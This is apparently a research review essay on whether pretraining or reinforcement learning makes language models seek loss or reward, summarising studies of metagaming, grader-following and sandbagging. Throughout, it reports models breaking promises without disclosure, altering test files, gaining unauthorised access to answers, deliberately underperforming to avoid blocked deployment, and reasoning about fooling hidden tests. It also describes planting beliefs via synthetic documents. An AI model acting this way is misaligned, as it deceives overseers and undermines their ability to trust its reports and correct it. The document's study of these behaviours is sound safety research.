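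| Kind of myopia | What a myopic model would not do | How pretraining affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Think about the future | Works against it, because looking ahead can improve the present prediction |
| Value | Give up present accuracy for later accuracy | Works against it, because later losses shape earlier calculations |
| Consequence-blindness | Choose an output for its effects | Never penalises it, because the output has no effect on the text |

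A model that predicts recorded chess moves by working out the likely replies is modeling the future, but only to get the current token right.

Pretraining works against value myopia because the gradients from later predictions also adjust earlier calculations. If we imagine separate parameters at every position, the slope for the parameters at position i is:

slope at i = slope of loss i + slope of loss i+1 + ... + slope of the last loss

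Suppose a calculation at the fourth word takes up capacity and raises the loss there by 0.02 nats, but its result lowers the loss at the ninth word by 0.10 nats. The total loss falls by 0.08 nats, so gradient descent strengthens the calculation. This trade-off arises only when the network is too small to do all the work for both words.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested whether networks prepare in this way. They distinguish "pre-caching", in which a model computes something that doesn't help with the present token but will help with later ones, from "breadcrumbs", in which the computations that best serve the present token also happen to help with later ones. To separate the two, they trained some models with the gradients from later losses removed, so that training could not reward a computation for helping with later tokens.

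In an artificial task, each position contained a random number x. The correct answer was usually x itself, but with probability p it was the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small network can't easily calculate ten sines at once, so it helps to calculate each one when its number appears. When p was 0.01, there was about a 90 percent chance that a given sine would never be used, because 0.99^10 = 0.904. With ordinary training, the network still learned to calculate the sines in advance. Its error, adjusted for p, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a network trained without gradients from later positions and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero.

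The result was weaker for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, where breadcrumbs seemed to explain most of the useful preparation, but a noticeable amount in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. On text generated from a formal grammar, the network's activity before an output mainly contained information about the next few tokens. On path-finding tasks, it contained comparatively more information about later tokens, even in models trained only on next-token prediction.

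"Value" is a misleading name for what drives pre-caching, because a network can calculate sines early without representing later accuracy or preferring it to anything else.

The largest difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning is that pretraining is consequence-blind. Suppose again that the next token is equally likely to be A or B, that ten fully predictable tokens follow A, and that the ten tokens after B have a total loss of 6.93 nats. In pretraining, the average slope for A's logit is zero when the model gives each token a probability of 0.5. Now suppose the model chooses the token itself, and its reward is minus the loss on the next ten tokens. The reward is 0 for A and −6.93 for B, so a policy-gradient step of size 1 raises A's logit by 0.5 × (0 + 3.47) = 1.73 on average. The model learns to steer towards text that is easy to predict because its reward depends on what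 follows its choice.

Consequence-blind training doesn't guarantee a harmless model. A model might pursue something like power for its own sake, even though training never rewarded power as a means to an end. Hubinger and colleagues also describe how a model that learns to manage its own computation could come to treat the rest of the world as another resource for making predictions. They think it would be very difficult to tell from a model's behaviour whether it correctly distinguishes itself from the rest of the world.

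Such differences help explain why Hubinger worries less about pretraining than about reinforcement learning. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he lowered his estimate that scaled-up pretraining would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent. In early 2024 he had put the risk at 20–25 percent for reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. He argues that a purely predictive loss should produce "a predictor, not an agent", and that experience with larger models has supported this. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* doubts that long training on outcomes leads to doom by default, but still considers it more dangerous than pretraining.

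Hubinger's percentages are personal judgements about catastrophe, so they are only indirect evidence about loss-seeking. A model that wanted low loss on the token it was currently predicting would have had no reason to do anything dramatic in pretraining, and its outputs would have looked like those of a good predictor. The absence of visible trouble is therefore better evidence against power-seeking agents than against such loss-seekers.

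### Reasons to think loss is the more natural goal

There is also a case that prediction loss is the more natural goal. A model in reinforcement learning may face unit tests on one task, a human rater on the next and an answer key on a third. To aim at reward in general, it needs a concept that covers all of them and a way to work out which one applies. The pretraining loss uses the same formula for every token, so a single unchanging aim would fit all of training. Some researchers also think this aim would be very simple to encode.

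The loss also scores exactly the behaviour it selects. A coding model could come to value working code or passing tests instead of reward, but pretraining has no intermediate result between the prediction and its score that could replace the loss as a goal. If a predictor has any aim for its own output, accurate prediction is the obvious candidate. Even Wheaton, who considers deceptive alignment very unlikely, allows that pretrained models might have "extremely myopic goals like next-token prediction", though he expects such goals to change once further training begins.

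This is a good argument that prediction would be an easy goal to acquire. But predicting the next token is a different goal from getting a low score, and representing the score is less useful when the loss function never changes. Identifying the grader gives a model no information about what to do if there is only one, but it gives two bits if there are four equally common graders that reward different answers.

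### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

The variety of tasks in reinforcement learning might itself encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this with a mathematical model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that rely on "local" skills suited to the task. If f is the fraction of attempts that involve reward-seeking, s is their average reward and l is the average reward of the others, then

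expected reward = f × s + (1 − f) × l

Reward-seeking becomes more common when s is greater than l. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and both can eventually reach the maximum, so neither kind of reasoning is necessary for perfect performance. What a model learns in one environment (one kind of training task) partly carries over to similar ones.

Suppose f is 0.01, s is 0.8 and l is 0.4. Let the log-odds of f grow at the rate f × (1 − f) × (s − l), which is about 0.004, and the log-odds of l at the rate (1 − f) × l × (1 − l), which is about 0.24. Reward-seeking has a large advantage, but the model rarely tries it, so f rises only from 1 percent to about 1.01 percent by the time the local skill catches up.

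Now suppose there are 100 such environments, and the habit of thinking about reward transfers fully between them while local skills don't transfer at all. The growth rate for f starts at 0.4, because all 100 environments strengthen the same habit. The rate for each local skill is still 0.24. In this version, f passes 50 percent before the local skills catch up.

The post's simulations show the same pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to win, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The result holds when the environments differ, as long as reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

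The post also introduces "learnability", which is how quickly a skill improves with practice. Even if reasoning about reward gives no advantage at first, training could come to favor it because it improves faster. For example, a model that reasons about what the grader will reward may find strategies it would not otherwise have tried. One commenter welcomed the idea as an addition to the behavioral selection model but warned that learnability could instead favor a motive specific to the task, which might make the best strategies easier to notice.

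These results depend on strong assumptions. The toy model trains on all environments in parallel, adds up the effects of transfer, and assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help a model do it by seeking reward. The post calls some of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on language models in which researchers can set the initial advantage. In another simple simulation, *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the learned solution can depend on which strategies a model explores first. More variety would then help reward-seeking only if the model tried seeking reward early enough.

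A reader of *Physics of RL* raised a more basic difficulty, which is that something can work across many environments without being reward-seeking. Arithmetic does, and it has nothing to do with reward. Another reader wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking always depends on competence at the particular task, a network might do better to use its capacity for that competence instead.

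### Whether varied documents would favour loss-seeking

Pretraining documents are at least as varied as the tasks in reinforcement learning, so the toy model might seem to predict that pretraining favours loss-seeking. In the pretraining version of the model, the environments are recipes, court judgments and computer programs, and the local skills are habits for predicting each of them. Training on every kind of document could strengthen a general habit of working out what would lower the loss.

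But the general habit grows in the toy model only if it has some advantage, and a loss-seeker gives the same probabilities as a data-modeller with the same knowledge and computing power. If s equals l, the growth rate is zero however many kinds of document there are. If reasoning about loss takes up computation and makes s slightly smaller than l, the habit would shrink 100 times as fast with 100 kinds of document as with one.

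Loss-seeking could have an advantage over narrow habits, because a habit suited to recipes doesn't help with court judgments. But it would also have to compete with a data-modeller's general skill of inferring what kind of document it is reading, who probably wrote it and what that person knows. This skill applies to both recipes and court judgments, and it requires no reference to a score. Models trained with reinforcement learning also learn general skills, such as arithmetic, but reward-seeking can still outperform those skills where a grader accepts a wrong answer, and pretraining has no such cases.

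Aiming at low loss doesn't obviously speed up learning either. Thinking about reward might do so by suggesting actions to try, but a predictor doesn't have to discover the correct token. Reasoning about loss might still help a model direct its computation towards difficult passages, and this skill might improve unusually fast. Even then, a network could learn to recognise difficult passages without aiming at low loss.

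The competition may change when developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible, but uncertain, that the resulting model still predicts text, now under some condition, such as that a very helpful person is writing. They also describe two ways training could instead produce an agent. The model might first predict a helpful person in full, and gradient descent might then remove everything except the parts that pursue that person's goals. Or the right condition might take so much information to specify that a model with its own goal, which works out what earns reward, would be simpler. They suggest mixing pretraining text into this later training so that the model keeps using its broader prediction skill.

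## Evidence from models trained with reinforcement learning

If a model can get more reward by attending to its grader, reinforcement learning should make models do so more often. Researchers have looked for this in real training runs, first by reading what models write about their graders and then by changing what models believe about those graders. They developed the second method because of difficulties with the first, and the second comes closer to the criterion for a goal used throughout this debate.

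### What models write about their graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied models' written reasoning. They take the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move with knowledge from outside the game, and use it for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story a task presents. In one of their examples, a model given an impossible programming task writes about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer and whether they would catch its workaround.

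Researchers examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's reasoning model o3, a stage that aimed to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. An automated monitor read the model's reasoning and flagged metagaming, which became more common in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. A narrower category, reasoning that the task might be an alignment test, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on the alignment tests, although this stage of training included no such tests. It stayed at zero on the engineering tasks.

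Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a task that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also didn't get significantly better at distinguishing records of tests from records of real use when the researchers asked it to. Training therefore seems to have changed how readily the model used its knowledge of its situation more than how much it knew. This fits Turner's later concession about models that have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

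The increase also depended on the consequences of the score. In one version of a question-answering test, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In another version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about being in an evaluation increased over training only in the first version, so the model had not simply picked up a habit of mentioning tests.

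Later alignment training affected metagaming very differently from test to test. Between the end of the capabilities stage and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent in the log task, changed little in the impossible programming task (62.1 to 58.3 percent), and rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent in the question-answering test. The fall in the log task is hard to interpret because the model may have stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of conversations sampled from OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03 percent of assistant turns sampled from ChatGPT.

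Metagaming is weaker evidence than it may look, because a model can reason about its grader and then ignore it. In a survey about its desire for power, the model reasoned more about oversight and reward as training went on, but its rate of misaligned answers ended close to where it began. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare in the training tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that they often could not tell from the written reasoning why the model acted as it did.

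Anthropic has reported similar reasoning in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. According to Højmark and colleagues, who review these cards, early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and shaped their output accordingly. Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

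Some of the evidence in the system cards comes from the models' internal activity. A monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and that this difference grew over training. When researchers steered the activity away from the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

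The fall in reward is probably the most informative of these observations because it suggests that the model's representation of the grader helped it score well, as Christiano expected. But steering can also disturb other computations, and a representation can contribute to reward without reward being the model's goal.

### Changing the belief and watching the behaviour

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI define reward-seeking counterfactually. To apply this definition without relying on what models write, they train two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about its grader.

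The researchers install the beliefs by "synthetic document finetuning". A language model writes thousands of news articles, internal memos, blog posts and academic papers that treat an invented claim as true, and the researchers train the model under study to predict these documents. This training uses next-token loss, so it doesn't reward any particular way of acting on the claim. The documents also never describe a model acting on the claim, because the model under study might then imitate the description.

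Most of the invented claims concern coding style. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automated grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Each copy trains once on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens, and both copies then do the same programming tasks. The measurement is the difference between them:

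gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops) − (rate of comprehensions when users want them and the grader wants loops)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap. The style doesn't affect whether the code works, so a competent programmer would have no other reason to switch styles.

The opposing preference is necessary because models infer one authority's preferences from another's. In early experiments, the documents gave only one authority's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional European regulation required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aimed only to please users might infer that users like whatever the grader likes. The example about the capital of France raised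 the same problem.

### Why the belief is not in the prompt

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work. Højmark and colleagues had two reasons to expect this to fail. Many of the claims are implausible, such as that OpenAI's leadership has strict views on quotation marks, so a model would probably not believe them if it read them in a prompt. A capable model might also recognise the conflict as a test and give whatever answer it thinks the testers want.

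Two checkpoints of o3 (copies saved at different points in training) both shifted towards the style that the prompt attributed to the grader, but the early checkpoint shifted more in some versions of the prompt and the late one in others. Results for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, were even less stable. When the conflict was in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over the two other authorities by 19 and 40 percentage points. When the researchers added a short label that named the task "subtle bug", those gaps changed to −9 and −5. Because one added line can reverse the result, this measurement is not much use for following a disposition through training.

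Højmark and colleagues also distrust the prompt method because it did not find the increase in reward-seeking that they expected. This reason is weaker, because they were trying to find out whether reward-seeking increases. They acknowledge that they would expect mixed results from prompts whether or not the underlying tendency was growing. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response to any preference stated in a prompt.

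### A check on models with known targets

To test whether the method can identify whom a model is trying to please, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a chosen authority. They placed gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in a workspace where graders, users and OpenAI's leadership wanted incompatible things. They instructed it to favour one of the three, kept the runs in which it did, and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared to be its own aim. They then removed the instruction and trained on these runs, producing three models, one for each authority.

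On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three models. For example, the model trained to please graders had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when the documents set the grader against users. On three other kinds of programming task, the method still identified the right target for the model trained to please graders and the one trained to please leadership, but the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on all three kinds of task.

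The researchers attribute this failure to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader on all four kinds of task, and training it to please users moved the gap towards users every time, though usually not far enough. This explanation is plausible, but it means the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing which authority the model favours overall. Differences in how believable the documents are could also bias any single measurement towards one authority, but they would matter less when comparing two checkpoints trained on the same documents.

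### The trend during o3's training

In the main experiment, Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints from the capabilities stage of o3's training and set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and European law, a control that should matter little to a programming model. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the six pairs, three features of coding style and two directions.

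The researchers tested the copies on 14 programming evaluations. Ten involve a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code. They measured the gaps in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate of a given style, because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move in percentage points.

Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints. In each case, the estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everything it read about authorities.

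The trend was clear on short Python tasks, but on programming tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank (the probability that it grew was 17 percent). Across the ten evaluations with a moral conflict, 20 of the 30 comparisons involving the grader had at least a 95 percent probability of an increase. All the checkpoints came from one training run, so these probabilities account for chance variation in the model's answers but not for differences between training runs.

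A late checkpoint might also have a larger gap because it is better at remembering or using the documents. When the researchers asked directly about the grader's preferences, all four checkpoints answered almost perfectly. But the late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning, even in stretches of similar length. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the runs in which the model correctly recalled a preference, and the average gap still grew. This check used very few runs because it excluded nearly 99 percent or more of the early checkpoint's runs on each of the ten added evaluations.

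The models' reasoning also makes it less clear that they were choosing the grader over someone else. On the four original evaluations, they wrote about the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, and almost never mentioned what users or leadership wanted or what the law required. In many runs, they may have considered only the grader's preference. That is still a form of sensitivity to the grader, and it grew during training, as the hypothesis predicts. But it is weaker than knowingly siding with the grader against a developer.

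### Breaking a promise

An experiment on honesty provides better evidence about such conflicts. The model has to complete a programming task with a file-editing tool that requires administrator rights. A supervisor will grant the rights only if the model promises never to use the tool. The model can therefore finish the task only by breaking its promise.

Before the test, one copy of each checkpoint was trained on documents in which the grader rewards completing tasks by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 runs, with the log-odds calculated from the rounded rates.

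| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have done the opposite and broken its promise more often when the grader rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint followed the grader very strongly. In one run that the researchers chose as an illustration, it recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. But it reasoned that the grader would fail it if the unit tests didn't pass, and it broke the promise without telling anyone.

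The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87 percent before it read any documents. Documents that said the grader rewards completion therefore changed the rate little, and nearly all of the gap came from documents that said it rewards honesty. One explanation is that the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, as they usually had in its training. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting point, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent, regardless of what they said about the grader.

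A second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies a regulatory report, showed the same pattern, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. Both tests resemble situations in the synthetic documents, which probably made the installed beliefs easier to apply. The model was often less likely to draw on these beliefs in more complicated tasks.

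### Habits of cheating and sensitivity to the grader

A model might learn to cheat on tests without any general interest in its grader. For instance, it could acquire a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests, one piece of what Mallen calls a patchwork. To see whether cheating comes with a more general interest in the grader, Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both models had learned to get solutions accepted by altering the test files.

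One, a version of gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour for comprehensions on short Python tasks, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other, a version of Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the unmodified model. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss model had absorbed its training more deeply and reasoned about reward more explicitly.

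The synthetic documents never mentioned how these models cheated, and a habit of editing test files would not explain a change in how a model builds lists. The larger gaps therefore suggest that training on exploitable tests strengthened a general tendency to do what the grader rewards. The evidence is much stronger for gpt-oss-120b than for Kimi K2.5, whose gaps on the promise task were sometimes smaller after the same kind of training, although those estimates were very uncertain. The documents also concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which have no obvious authority over Kimi K2.5, a model from another company.

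### Whether the finetuned copies represent the original model

All of these results rest on the assumption that training on the documents changes the intended beliefs and nothing else that matters. The researchers did not broadly compare the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks before and after this training, but they found that the models trained to cheat still cheated afterwards. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat passed an impossible test in 39 percent of runs, compared with 16 percent for the ordinary version, mostly by writing code that made an exception for that test.

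The measurements could also mislead if the models recognised that the documents were made up. The researchers used other language models to search about 80,000 runs for such doubts, reviewed the most suspicious cases themselves, and found one run in which a model wondered whether the information was a red herring. The search could only detect doubts that a model had written down. More capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will keep working.

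Chance differences between training runs seem to be a smaller problem. Each result came from a single finetuned copy. But when the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates varied only from 82 to 86 percent. The five sets of documents overlapped by more than four fifths, and the experiment used an earlier version of the procedure, so the true variation could be somewhat larger, but it would have to be many times larger to explain a 78-point gap.

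A failure to find reward-seeking would be harder to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training procedure extensively before they got reliable results. If a new model showed no gap, it might be indifferent to its grader, or the documents might not have affected it.

### Reward as an end or as a means

These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning never produces a model that tracks its training signal. They are consistent with Christiano's expectation that training will tend to select for attention to reward when that attention leads to higher reward. They don't refute Turner's more specific claim that agents will not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily", because the method can't determine why a model follows its grader.

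Terminal and instrumental reward-seekers would both break the promise if they believed that the grader rewards finished tasks, and Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both. In Mallen's terms, the late checkpoint could be a fitness-seeker, a schemer, or a patchwork in which one piece responds to graders in programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also count evaluators and monitors that play no part in training as graders, so a model could meet their definition by wanting approval from whoever is checking its work.

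To separate these motives, researchers need situations in which a high score doesn't bring its usual benefits. The study that OpenAI published includes one, a question-answering test on which a high score would block the model's deployment. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8 percent of runs, compared with 1.7 percent at the end of the capabilities stage. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that the consequences for deployment or for the model's capabilities were at least part of the reason. This seems to be evidence of a goal beyond the test score, although a model that reasons about hidden evaluations might also have guessed that the real grader would reward underperformance, in which case it would still have been seeking a high score.

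None of these experiments measured whether a model aims at low prediction loss. The early o3 checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute even its small gap to pretraining. The gap also grew during a kind of training in which, unlike in pretraining, the score can differ from how well the model did the task.

The method bears on one step of the argument that pretraining could produce a model that seeks low loss. Predicting documents was the copies' only source of information about what their graders supposedly rewarded, and they used that information to choose actions in programming tasks that the documents did not contain. Knowledge of a scoring rule learned through next-token prediction can therefore guide behaviour towards a better score, at least in a model that reinforcement learning has already given some tendency to seek one. Finding out whether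 pretraining alone produces such a tendency would require the same kind of test on a base model.

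## Evidence from pretrained models, and a test that could separate the views

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a base model acts on beliefs about its own loss. People have informally asked language models about this, but a prompt about prediction also changes the text the model is predicting, so the answer reveals little about motive. Researchers have instead measured abilities that a loss-seeker would need, such as using facts it has read about itself, but a data-modeller could have most of these abilities too.

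Language models have learned enough about loss to forecast the training loss of other models, as *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) shows. In one example, a forecaster saw the early part of a small model's loss curve and a description of how that model was trained, and its forecasts of later values were off by 0.045 on average. With only the curve, the same forecaster was off by 0.58, and repeating the last value would have been off by 1.24. But forecasting loss is a prediction task like any other, and a model can do it well without aiming to lower its own loss.

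### Using facts from earlier training

A model that acted on beliefs about its loss would have to use information from training that isn't in its current input. Berglund and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning, and in 2023 they tested it on base models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families. They finetuned the models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then gave the models a question in English addressed to Pangolin and checked whether the models answered in German.

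The largest GPT-3 model mostly failed when it trained on 300 copies of each description. Its accuracy over seven such chatbots was at most 6 percent, compared with 2 percent before finetuning, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17 percent. Larger models generally did better. When the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, the model had to combine two documents, and the best accuracy was 9 percent.

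A data-modeller would show the same result without needing to believe that it is Pangolin. If the documents say that Pangolin answers in German, a German answer is the best prediction of what follows a question to Pangolin.

Berglund and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a LLaMA model to write film reviews as Pangolin. It received up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 points for writing in German. After 500 steps, models first trained on text about Pangolin wrote in German 88 percent of the time and averaged a reward of 9.16. Models without that training never found the larger reward and averaged about 0.95.

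This doesn't require reward-seeking either. The descriptions made German more likely in Pangolin's reviews, so the models produced it and training reinforced it. Afterwards, they tended to answer in German even under other chatbots' names, which suggests that training had created a habit that no longer depended on the descriptions.

Later experiments on "cross-context abduction" tested the reverse problem, whether a model can work out which description fits its own behaviour. The experimenter finetuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, including Axolotl, which favours words beginning with vowels. Both this model and a copy not trained on the descriptions then went through seven rounds of finetuning on answers with a steadily increasing share of such words. The model trained on the descriptions reached a share of 50 percent after four rounds, and the other copy after seven. GPT-4o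 mini, a smaller model, showed no clear difference.

One reader took this as support for the hypothesis that a model uses what it learned earlier to minimize the loss in later training. But the descriptions could have sped up learning just by giving the model a concept that gradient descent could strengthen. If the model had worked out that it was Axolotl, it should have identified itself as Axolotl more often as its behaviour changed. Its self-identification as Axolotl increased only until the second round, whereas the sharpest increase in vowels came after the third. These results were preliminary, and the experimenter had not checked them by extensive repetition. Even a clear success would not have ruled out a data-modeller, since predicting text ordinarily involves working out who is speaking from how they speak.

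### What models report about themselves

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe habits they learned only from examples. They finetuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions whose target answer was always the riskier option, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 instead of a certain $50. The examples avoided words such as "risk". When asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model answered "bold" 54 percent of the time, "aggressive" 23 percent and "reckless" 20 percent. A copy finetuned on the safer options always answered "cautious".

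These were chat models, so the experiment doesn't show that a base model can do this. A data-modeller could also give these answers by inferring what sort of character makes risky choices and predicting how that character would describe itself. The finetuned models also described other people, including a user's friend, as more fond of risk. Adding training questions about a few other people, with ordinary answers, almost removed this effect, even for people the new questions didn't mention. So the models could learn to connect the habit with one speaker, but this doesn't show whether they were examining themselves or modelling that speaker.

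*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that what language models say about themselves is generic. Models became much better at predicting their own behaviour after finetuning on that task, but the finetuning also changed the behaviour. The paper therefore compares the models with a predictor that knows only how other models behave on average. Similarly, if a base model writes that it was trained to minimize cross-entropy, it may only be repeating what is true of nearly every language model.

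### Preparing for later tokens

Good predictors have to look ahead, whatever their goals. In an informal test, someone gave GPT-3 a description of an orange predator from India in a zoo, followed by "The animal in the cage is". GPT-3 assigned a higher probability to "a" than to "an", apparently because it had inferred that the animal was a tiger. Looking ahead in this case only helped it predict the current token, the article.

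A model that sacrificed present accuracy for later accuracy would be more interesting. To find out how much of GPT-2's preparation is pre-caching and how much is breadcrumbs, which also serve the present token, Wu and colleagues trained versions of it with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million short passages of ordinary text:

| Model | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| No gradients from later losses to earlier calculations | 3.40 |
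| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats. It lowered the loss of the model trained without gradients from later losses by 1.93 nats, or 94 percent as much, although that training did not reward preparing for later tokens.

The researchers also estimated how much accuracy on the present token the ordinary model gave up. They trained another network that took its information about earlier tokens from the finished ordinary model, so it could use all its own computation for the present token. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's, so a model of this size gave up very little accuracy.

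Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger effect than Wu and colleagues did, using tiny models trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 nats with ordinary training and 3.29 without gradients from later losses. The two experiments used different texts and blocked gradients differently. Wu and colleagues let later losses adjust the parameters that determine what a position reads from earlier ones, while Rofin and colleagues appear to have blocked this too. The larger effect may therefore be partly due to a stricter test.

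Blocking these gradients hardly affected how well the tiny models represented grammar. Pre-caching seemed to matter more for broader properties of the text, such as how far into the story a passage came.

Rofin and colleagues also describe "circuit sharing". A network uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation that training builds because it helps at some positions will also run at positions where it doesn't help. They studied this in a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, and the gradient from the next prediction did not detectably train the network to represent those squares. The network still represented them, though less well, because of pre-caching and circuit sharing.

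This slightly weakens the argument that reasoning about loss would atrophy. If such reasoning improved predictions on machine-learning papers, for example, it might also run on recipes, because the model uses the same parameters for both. But it would still have to improve predictions on some text.

Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. They trained a simple predictor to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the model's internal activity. The predictor relied less on features that mainly affected the model's later predictions than on features that mainly affected its next one. They regard this as strong evidence that looking ahead comes from breadcrumbs and not from implicit planning. A data-modeller would look ahead in this way, and it would also pre-cache if its capacity were limited.

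### Early behavioural tests

In a 2022 experiment, other researchers looked for this kind of sacrifice in what models choose to write. They used more than 1,000 prompts that asked a model to choose with equal probability between two statements, labelled A and B, one harmless and the other offensive or false. They measured only the probability of each label. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to give suitable responses, assigned less probability to the offensive statement's label than base GPT-3 models did.

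The researchers first took this to mean that the models were avoiding what they would have to write next. They later realised that a model that aimed only to predict the present token could behave the same way if it associated the label with the offensive words beside it in the prompt. They planned a follow-up in which some prompts would require the model to repeat the whole statement and others only the label. If a model avoided the offensive option more when it had to repeat the whole statement, that would be better evidence of a sacrifice.

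Avoiding a label that leads to an insult would still not show that the model aimed at low loss. A data-modeller predicting a polite assistant would also avoid that label, because the assistant would be unlikely to write the insult. One commenter argued that the behaviour is the same with or without a prompt asking for politeness, so it makes no sense to call it short-sighted in only one of the two cases.

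The researchers also suggested a test that would suit base models better. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text, followed 9,999 times by ordinary English and once by a strange symbol and then a long row of the letter "a". A data-modeller would give the symbol a probability of 0.0001 after "this". A model that steered towards predictable text would choose the symbol far more often, because the row of letters is easy to predict. But a loss-seeker that aimed only at low loss on the present token would also give the symbol a probability of 0.0001, so the test could detect only loss-seekers that steer towards predictable text.

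Some indirect evidence suggests that pretraining does not produce models that steer towards predictable text. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models do better than models with further training at tasks that need unpredictable outputs, such as generating random numbers or playing rock-paper-scissors. The further-trained models chose "7" too often as a random number. If pretraining produced steering towards predictable text, we would expect base models to have such habits. The evidence is only modest, because a model might steer only when it believed that something was scoring its output.

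### Text about AI in the training data

Changing the pretraining text about AI can greatly change how a model writes as an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One received ordinary data, and another received data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two received ordinary data plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

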